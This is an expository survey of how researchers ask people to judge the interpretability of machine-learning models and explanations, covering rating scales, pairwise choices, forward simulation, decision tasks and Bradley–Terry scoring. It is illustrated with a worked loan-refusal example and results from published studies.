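# Asking People Which Explanations and Models Are Interpretable, and Whether Their Answers Can Be Relied On

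## What people are asked to judge

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past cases to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a refusal. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Since this definition refers to a human, the obvious test is to ask people. In a process known as elicitation, researchers show people explanations and ask them to rate, compare or use those explanations. They treat the answers as evidence about which explanations are good, which models are easy to understand, or which model to build next. An explanation can be any account a person is given of a model or one of its outputs, from a drawing of the whole model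 to one sentence about one decision.

### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

Some models are simple enough to read directly. A small decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions that a reader can follow to the answer. A logistic regression is a short formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the American credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression for its credit models and cites interpretability as a reason. By Lipton's strictest test, a model is readable if a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Size can matter more than type. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network, which chains many small formulas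 in layers.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people recruited online. The participants worked through decision trees, logistic regressions and very small neural networks by hand, using invented data, and then said what the model would output if the input changed slightly. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of arithmetic and logical operations rose. Trees and logistic regressions were easier than the neural networks. The number of operations depends on the input as well as the model. In one tree, one input needed 17 operations and another 32.

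Large neural networks fail any such test, so researchers produce an explanation afterwards. A heatmap colours the words or pixels of an input by their estimated importance to the output. A local imitation is a simple formula fitted to the large model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. A written reason is a sentence or two of ordinary language, often from a second model trained on human-written explanations. Language models now write such reasons about their own outputs, and many also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats highlights, free-text reasons and reasoning traces as separate forms with different strengths.

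If a decision tree is itself the model, showing it to people cannot give them a wrong description of the model. A heatmap or a sentence is separate from the model, so it can describe the model wrongly. A tree can also be a separate explanation. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) gives the example of a tree forty levels deep that approximates a more complex model. Removing everything below the tenth level makes the tree easier to read but a less accurate description of the model.

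### One refused loan, two explanations

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns $38,000 a year, has used 85% of her credit card limit and opened her oldest account two years ago. She has never missed a payment. The lender's model is too large to read, but its behaviour on people with no missed payments is known exactly. It refuses those who have used more than 70% of their card limit and have no account older than three years, and approves the rest. Income has no effect.

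The lender could send her either of these:

- Short explanation: "Your income is too low."
- Long explanation: "You have used more than 70% of your card limit and your oldest account is less than three years old. Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal, and your income made no difference."

Plausibility is how clear and convincing an explanation seems to its reader. The short explanation would probably seem plausible, since most people expect lenders to care about income. But plausibility varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the bad reasoning. A loan officer who knew this model well would find the short explanation absurd.

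Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Only the long explanation is faithful. Real cases are rarely this clear, partly because formal measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

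In forward simulation, a person uses an explanation to predict what the model will output. Take two new applicants, neither with any missed payments:

| New applicant | Prediction from the short explanation | Prediction from the long explanation | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $95,000, has used 85% of the card limit, oldest account two years | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Earns $30,000, has used 40% of the card limit, oldest account two years | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

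A reader of the short explanation gets both wrong.

A proxy is a stand-in for interpretability that a researcher can compute without asking anyone, such as the number of nodes in a tree. Word count would be a crude proxy for the interpretability of written reasons. By that measure, the five-word explanation is more interpretable than the 35-word one.

American lenders face a version of this choice because the law requires them to give the main reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on that rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted. So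 the lender in the example could write "card balance and length of credit history", which is short and accurate but gives no thresholds, and a reader could not predict much from it. Shanklin and colleagues worry about a lender who gives an innocuous reason when the real basis of the refusal was a protected characteristic such as race.

### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim began by asking why anyone needs an explanation. Some systems don't need one, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. An explanation is needed when the designers could not write down everything they wanted. For example, a bank may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness to build into it, so someone has to examine the model's reasons to check whether it is fair. Whether an explanation makes that check possible depends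 on the person checking, so a formula alone cannot determine this.

They complained that the field relied instead on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare a class of models, such as short rule lists, interpretable and then look for the most accurate model in it. This gives no way to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored typical cases), or to tell whether a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with a week to spare need the same kind of explanation. They proposed three levels of evaluation, from the most realistic and expensive to the cheapest.

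In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do their real task, or part of it. For the loan model, experienced loan officers would review refusals with each kind of explanation, and the researcher would count how many mistaken refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such studies to include, as a baseline, how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

In *human-grounded* evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified version of the real task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in a refused application for the model to approve it. Ordinary people are cheaper and easier to find than experts, and the researcher can control things like time pressure. These studies don't establish how well the results carry over to the real task.

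*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a proxy instead of experiments on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy or the class of models, but they also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. If a new method yields smaller decision trees, for example, that shows an improvement in interpretability only if someone has established that smaller trees are easier for people to use.

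The credibility of the less demanding levels of evaluation therefore depends on the more demanding ones. Slack and colleagues tested part of this connection by asking whether the operation count could serve as a proxy. Their results support the count as a guide to whether people can work out a model's output. The study did not address the loan officer's problem of spotting a refusal that should never have happened.

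Few researchers seem to have followed the advice. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested human evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) tested their explanations on people. The figure is probably too low, because the search would have missed papers that described their human studies in other words. In an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, the share was one in five.

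### Why approval cannot establish faithfulness

Herman gave an early reason why more human studies would not solve everything. People tend to trust and understand models that match what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, some explanations will eventually score well in human evaluations because they agree with the mistake. Herman distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as accurate about the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Publication could make the problem worse by leading researchers to copy whichever methods scored best with users.

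*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, argues that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness, because people who rate an explanation are reporting its plausibility. To judge faithfulness, they would have to know how the model reached its output, and someone who knew that would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare others with.

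Jacovi and Goldberg applied the rule to task performance as well. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon find the heatmaps that highlight content words more convincing, rely on the model more when they see them, and make better decisions. Yet every heatmap would be false, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output. As an example of the harm, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

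Recent experiments support this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied models in a controlled setting where they could rely on misleading shortcuts. It reports that two training methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their fidelity, and that one could not be inferred from the other.

The argument is very strong against ratings. It is somewhat weaker against forward simulation, where a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output and is scored against the real output rather than asked for an opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation among the existing ways to test faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts a similar principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. Using related inputs matters because someone who knew the right answer could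 take highlighted punctuation as a sign of error and so guess the model's output on the original input. They couldn't do this on a new input with no heatmap.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so with enough effort one can always find an input where the two differ. They wanted researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. For example, the long loan explanation is exact for people with no missed payments but may be quite wrong for everyone else.

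### Accurate explanations that nobody can use

Faithfulness alone is not enough either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes two programs, one that turns a model's internal activity into text and another that reconstructs the activity from the text. The text could end up as ordinary words used as a private code, in which case the reconstruction would succeed but a human reader would learn nothing.

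An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The court suggested that one suitable way to explain this is to describe how far the result would have changed with different data.

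Researchers have made the same complaint about their own measures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) objected that common faithfulness scores leave people out entirely, so the method with the best score may have no practical use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the field to judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that explanations should be useful, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. The loan example supports both points. An applicant who is wrongly told that she was refused because her income is too low may take a second job, apply again and be refused again. If the lender instead sends her the model's millions of weights, the information is accurate but she can't use it.

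Suppose that 80 of 100 online volunteers call the short explanation the more interpretable of the two. To use that result, a researcher has to infer something beyond it. The researcher might infer that the choices measure a quantity, interpretability, that can rank other explanations or guide the search for a better model. The researcher might also infer that other judges, such as loan officers or refused applicants, would answer the same way, or that an explanation people find clear is true of the model. In this example, the last inference would fail even if all 100 volunteers agreed.

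## Choosing the question: ratings, choices, timed tasks and decisions

The 100 volunteers in the loan example chose which of two explanations was clearer. If the researcher had instead asked them to rate each explanation, predict the lender's next decision or judge some applications themselves, the other explanation might have done better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can change things that may affect it, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and measure its possible effects, such as how well people predict the model's output. The same change may improve one outcome and worsen another.

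### Rating scales

In a rating question, people usually rate how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale of five or seven points. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed for explainable AI, covers whether an explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete and helps the reader judge when to trust the system. Many researchers write their own statements. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" and "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content".

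A rating takes a few seconds to give, and the researcher doesn't need to know a right answer. Ratings measure plausibility and related impressions such as trust. Some people give higher marks than others whatever they see, so Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, subtracted each person's average before comparing ratings.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from ratings than the ratings justify. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), people rated three displays of a risk prediction: the raw logical rules, a graph of the contributing factors and a list of the same factors. They rated the graph and the list as more useful than the rules. The researchers concluded that simpler presentation had significantly improved interpretability without undermining the accuracy of the content,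 but usefulness ratings can't support the claim about accuracy.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain a device or a natural phenomenon. The effect is stronger for causal knowledge, such as how a crossbow works, than for facts, such as the names of capital cities. One suspected cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together.

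Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people studying a loan model. The participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. The shading came from Shapley values, which divide the difference between a borrower's estimate and the average estimate among the facts about that borrower. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points from a starting point of 32%.

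The 107 people who took part online rated their own understanding five times on a seven-point scale. Their average was 4.33 after they had studied the predictions alone, and 4.75 after they had explored the shading. It changed little after they wrote down how they thought the model worked (4.61) and after they answered eight questions about its predictions (4.63). They answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, while guessing would have produced 1.86. When they saw their results, their average rating dropped to 3.64, lower than before they had seen any explanation. Another 40 people did the tasks with a moderator on a video call and spent longer on them. Their average fell earlier, from 4.60 to 3.95, when they had to write down how the model worked.

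If Chromik and colleagues had stopped after the second rating, they would have reported that the shading improved people's understanding. It may have, since people scored better than chance on the test. But everyone who took the test had seen the shading, so its contribution is unknown.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) later found a similar gap with a different kind of system in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They trained four programs to play the video game Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for losing a life quickly. The 100 participants saw a position in the game with an explanation of the program's behaviour, and had to say which goal the program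 had been trained for. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, then rated that kind from 1 to 5. Guessing would have given 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
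| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of the game screen | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers based on the sentence were little better than guesses. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward chart had the worst ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

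The accuracy scores also need careful interpretation. Only the program whose goal was to lose a life predicted negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign on the reward chart. They were right about half the time for that goal and close to chance for the other three.

### Pairwise choices and rankings

In a pairwise comparison, people see two items and say which is more interpretable or which they prefer. In a ranking, they put several items in order. Both methods avoid the problem that one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. The number of pairs rises quickly with the number of items, so comparing every pair among ten explanations takes 45 questions. Forced choices can also be misleading, because people who find both items equally confusing still have to pick one.

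*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) allowed people to answer "neither". It compared logistic regression with a modified version called a linearised model. Because logistic regression produces its probabilities with an S-shaped curve, the same change in an input can change two people's probabilities by different amounts. In the paper's example, a weight of 1.61 means that one extra unit of the input multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about five. This raises a 10% risk to 36% and a 25% risk to 62.5%. The linearised model replaces the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Dividing the original weight by about 5.2 then gives the change in probability, so the extra unit adds 31 percentage points in both cases.

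The study analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JP Morgan. In each of six scenarios, they saw the weights of two unlabelled models, one linearised and one logistic, with an input and the resulting outputs. They then predicted how each output would change if one part of the input changed. They were slightly better with the linearised models at predicting the direction of the change, which can be read from the sign of a weight. The gap was much larger for the size of the change, with a 95% confidence interval of 23 to 50 percentage points. With the logistic models, the most common answer was "don't know".

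At the end, Dervovic and colleagues asked which kind of model was easiest to use. Thirteen people chose the linearised models and one chose the logistic models, but most said neither. Counting only people with a preference would have given a result of 13 to 1 and hidden the fact that most people didn't feel the difference, even though it was large. The experiment also casts doubt on logistic regression's reputation as a readable model, because even these participants, who worked with AI professionally, could not reliably say what the weights implied.

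Preferences also depend on who is choosing. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with an equation that predicted loan defaults by multiplying 42 features together, and reduced it to simpler forms. One was a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each risk condition, and another was a tally, which counts the conditions. People found the simplified forms easier to read, but their preferences among them varied with their professional background in finance or AI. Lumadjeng and colleagues also found that a simpler rule could still predict defaults well without reproducing the original equation's results. A lender could adopt such a rule as its new model, but presenting it as an explanation of the old one would be less defensible, even if people liked it.

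### Choices between bundles of attributes

A pairwise choice doesn't reveal what made one explanation more attractive. Conjoint analysis, a method from market research, varies several attributes of an explanation at once. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) applied it to online advertisements and loan decisions. The explanations listed three or six factors, and gave either specific facts, such as a website the person had visited, or general categories, such as sports websites. Some ranked the factors that had favoured the decision, and some also listed factors that had counted against it. Others were counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

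A statistical model then estimates a part-worth for each attribute, which is a number that is higher the more the attribute attracts people. Adding up the part-worths gives a total for the whole explanation. For refused loans, the average estimates included these:

| Attribute | Part-worth |
|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.461 |
| Three factors | −0.461 |
| Specific facts | 0.340 |
| General categories | −0.340 |
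| Counterfactual | 0.131 |
| Ranked list of favouring factors only | −0.030 |

A counterfactual with six specific facts therefore scores 0.932 and a ranked list of three general categories scores −0.831, a difference of 1.763. In the usual version of the model, a person with average tastes would choose the counterfactual with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.763), or about 85%.

The 216 respondents in the first study preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, for both advertisements and refused loans. They wanted specific facts about loans but general categories for advertisements. In a second study, with 960 respondents, counterfactuals were unpopular after a loan approval. After a refusal, people showed no significant preference among the formats.

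This method needs a believable scenario for every question and, usually, hundreds of respondents. It also can't separate the effects of differences that always occur together. The counterfactuals in these studies differed from the ranked lists in their use of text, pictures and numerical weights, any of which might have affected the choices. Respondents chose for an invented customer and never had to use the explanations. Their preference for six factors doesn't mean they would have understood six better than three.

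### Forward simulation, accuracy and time

Forward simulation questions have right answers, and response times can reveal differences when nearly everyone answers correctly. Lage and colleagues used forward simulation to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down. Knowing this would help a programmer decide what to limit when building a readable model. The programmer can also search for a model that keeps response times low.

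Their participants worked with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. For example, a rule might be that an alien who is laughing at the weekend wants vegetables or grains. The researchers varied the length of the rule set, how often the relevant conditions appeared in it, and the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that may recur in several rules.

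New concepts had the largest effect, each adding about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out in full. Lage and colleagues had predicted the opposite, according to their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

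They checked the ranking with three tasks: predicting the output, checking a suggested output, and saying whether a change to the input would make a right suggestion wrong or a wrong one right. The last task was generally the slowest and produced more mistakes than prediction, but the kinds of complexity came in the same order in all three. The food and medical versions also agreed. Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one version, 19 clearly went the same way in both, and the other two were inconclusive in the medical version. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable for decision sets, but it does not establish whether the ranking holds for trees or formulas. The ranking may also depend on the ranges the researchers chose, one to five concepts and two to ten lines.

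Forward simulation costs more than ratings. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online at $3 each, for sessions of about 19 minutes, but could use only 367 of them. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so those who remained were presumably better at logic than the general public. Instructions also affect the results. Because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, complexity affected their response times but had no clear effect on their mistakes.

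In this experiment, people's difficulty ratings rose with their response times. Lage and colleagues suggested that ratings might replace some of the harder tasks, but they warned that online workers earn more per hour when they answer quickly, so they may simply dislike slow questions. The later results from Dervovic and from Towers make the substitution look risky.

### Decisions made with the AI's help

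In a decision task, people do the job the AI is supposed to help with. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only the model's presentation. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden.

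The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. Those who saw the two-fact model with visible weights guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model with hidden weights, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. They reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions, but this had no visible effect on what they did.

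The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. Another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People without any model came closest to that price, and those with visible weights did worse than those with hidden weights. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

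Information overload seems the likeliest reason. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model. Those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

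Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice was about the same for the two-fact model with visible weights as for the eight-fact model with hidden weights. In the fourth experiment, the harm from visible weights almost disappeared for people who saw a note pointing out the odd layouts.

These experiments measured prediction and decision-making in the same people. Buçinca and colleagues separated the two because they suspected that prediction tasks force people to study explanations they would otherwise ignore. They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether each plate's fat content was above a certain level. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

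In Buçinca and colleagues' first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar plates. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both recommendations and explanations from the AI, and 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. Yet listing ingredients left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes. When its recommendation was wrong, they made the right decision 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar plates.

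The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They then asked 11 people to talk through their reasoning while making the same decisions, and eight preferred the similar plates. Talking aloud may have made them pay as much attention to the explanations as people in the prediction task had.

Even the layout of a model can change people's decisions. Suppose the lender from the earlier example also refuses anyone who has missed a payment. It could display its whole model as a rule: refuse applicants who have missed a payment, or who have used more than 70% of their card limit and have no account older than three years. It could also display the model as a points system that makes identical lending decisions, with two points for a missed payment, one for each of the other conditions, and refusal for anyone with two or more.

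*What do we even know about interpretability?* (Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman) compared these two kinds of display for a single model. People relied more on the points, which led to more serious errors. When the researchers made the points look more complicated by using non-whole numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rule. A related experiment in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared decisions made with a readable model and with a black box, taking account of people's existing beliefs. Readable models could lead people to follow them more than the available information justified. The size of this effect varied even between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable.

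Decision tasks are the most direct test of whether an explanation helps someone do a job, but they are demanding to run. They require cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, and comparison groups without explanations or without the AI. Buçinca and colleagues paid participants $5 each for the decision task and $2 for the prediction task. Good decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation shows.

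*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a paper on AI advice for clinicians, criticizes these experiments because they usually have people accept or reject an output that directly answers the question, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis. An AI that helped a doctor in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to an overlooked test result, would be hard to assess like this.

### Matching the question to the purpose

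Stumpf wrote in *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?* that the field lacks consistent human-centred measures and may need both subjective and objective ones. The experiments above suggest the following matches.

| What the researcher wants to know | Question format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers find the explanation clear or satisfying? | Rating scale | Treat the answer as an impression |
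| Do readers overestimate their understanding? | Ratings before and after a test | Show people their test results before the last rating |
| Which of a few explanations do readers prefer? | Pairwise choice or ranking | Allow "neither", and compare professions |
| What length, format or level of detail do readers want? | Choices between bundles of attributes | Test good and bad news separately |
| Can people work out what the model will do? | Forward simulation, with accuracy and time | Ask about the size of a change as well as its direction |
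| Can people tell what goal a system is pursuing? | Goal identification | Look for giveaways such as a minus sign |
| Do people make better decisions and catch mistakes? | Decisions with the AI's help | Include cases where the AI is wrong |

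## Turning answers into a score and a model

In any question format, people's answers are about the explanations or models they saw. To rank those items, predict opinions about others or search for a better model, a researcher has to convert the answers into a score. One approach gives each tested item its own score. Another calculates the score from measurable properties, such as the number of operations in a formula, so it also covers items that nobody has seen. With the second kind of score, a computer can search thousands of models for one that should be both accurate and easy to use.

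### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn pairwise choices into scores. Chatbot leaderboards use versions of it. In explainable AI, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) used it to find out which changes people would rather make to get a different decision from a model.

Each item has a score, written β. The probability that a person chooses A over B is

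P(A over B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

The chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning.

Suppose that 20 people compare explanations A and B, and 15 choose A. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. Then 12 of 20 people choose B over C. The odds are 1.5, so B's score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than C's. The two differences add up to 1.50, which gives odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. A person should therefore choose A over C with probability 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, although nobody has compared the two. Nine well-chosen pairs are enough to place ten explanations on one scale this way, which can save a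 lot of work.

Suppose that 20 people do compare A with C, and only 10 choose A instead of the expected 16. This could be due to chance. With 20 people per pair, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in 15 even if the model were right, so the researcher should ask more people. If the mismatch persists with 200 people per pair, no single scale can describe the choices. Perhaps people preferred A to B because A was shorter, but A and C were equally short and C used plainer words.

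A computer will still produce scores from such data. It finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, and it can count a tie as half a win for each side, as *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) did. For the three results above, the best-fitting scores imply that A beats B 63% of the time and beats C 62% of the time. They also put C slightly ahead of B, even though 12 of 20 people chose B over C. Someone who saw only the final ranking could not tell that it contradicted one of the three comparisons.

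Preferences can even be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, warn that this can happen when people make a long series of judgements and later ones reverse earlier ones. They tested six answer screens on 360 people who were helping a computer adjust text summaries or the colours of photographs. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people arrange them on a list, with gaps to indicate how much better one is than the next. People took longer over each screen, but ranking four options answers six pairwise questions. A ranking also can't be circular, though that doesn't prove the person had a consistent order in mind.

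The basic model also treats all judges as interchangeable. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds an estimate of each judge's reliability, so that careless answers count for less. But a judge who disagrees with the majority may simply have different needs. Among the simplified equations that Lumadjeng and colleagues tested, finance and risk staff preferred a form called the directional rule in 57% of assessments and points-based forms in 29%. AI researchers preferred the points-based forms in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. The overall winner in a mixed sample would therefore depend on who was recruited, and the directional rule would come out ahead only if more than about two-thirds of the judges worked in finance or risk.

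### Scores built from measurable features

Scoring each item separately gives no score for an item that nobody has judged. The researcher can instead replace β with a weighted sum of measurements of the item and use people's choices to estimate the weights. The part-worths for loan explanations worked the same way. The method can also correct for irrelevant influences. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by asking users to choose between two analyses of the same data, adds a term for people's tendency to favour an answer because of its position on the screen.

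*Learning Interpretability for Visualizations using Adapted Cox Models through a User Experiment* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016) built such a score for maps of data. The researchers used t-SNE, a program that places the items in a dataset on a flat map, keeping similar items close together where possible. They ran it on images of handwritten digits with different settings to produce different maps. Forty first-year university students saw two maps at a time and chose the one for which they best understood "how the computer had positioned the numbers". The researchers discarded "no preference" answers.

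Bibal and Frénay analysed the choices by adapting the Cox model, which statisticians normally use to study how long patients survive. For pairwise choices, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each map's score replaced by a weighted sum of five measurements of that map. One was the number of different digits on the map, and three described how clearly the digits formed separate groups. The fifth, neighbourhood preservation, was the extent to which images most alike in the original data were still neighbours on the map.

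The students made 3,294 choices. Thirty students made at least 30 choices each, and the researchers used 30 from each of them. They estimated the weights from 20 of these students and predicted the choices of the other 10, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The combined score matched 76.4% of the choices on average, compared with 71.5% for neighbourhood preservation alone, 68.5% for the best measure of separation, and 50% for guessing.

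The test used students whose choices had not helped set the weights, so the score evidently captured something that students had in common. In interviews, they said they were looking for separation between groups, but neighbourhood preservation predicted their choices better, even though it depends on the original data, which they couldn't take in by eye. Some of the score's failures came from personal quirks. Two students said that when they had no real preference, they chose one map because it looked like a clock. The experiment covered one dataset and one mapping program, and it relied on the students' own reports of which map they understood.

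In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) instead used questions with right answers. They worked on symbolic regression, in which a computer searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Researchers usually keep such formulas readable by limiting their size, but the team wanted to know which parts of a formula give people trouble.

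The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Each respondent answered eight questions. Four asked for a formula's output or its graph, and four asked how it behaved as one variable changed, for example whether it was defined throughout a given range. Respondents also rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In about 35 days, the survey collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, reached through university mailing lists, Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit.

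The researchers grouped formulas that had the same values on four counts and kept the 73 groups with at least ten answers. Each group's result was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 70% of answers were right and people on average chose the third of the four confidence levels, the result would be 0.70 × 0.67, or 47%. A linear formula fitted to the 73 results became the score:

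score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. The sum x1 + x2 + x3 has a size of 5 and contains two operations, so it scores 77.1. Adding a fourth variable lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking a cosine lowers it by 4.1 points, as much as adding four or five variables, and applying one such function directly to the result of another lowers it by 4.5 more. A measure based on size alone would penalize an extra variable more than a cosine, because the variable adds two components to a formula and the cosine adds one.

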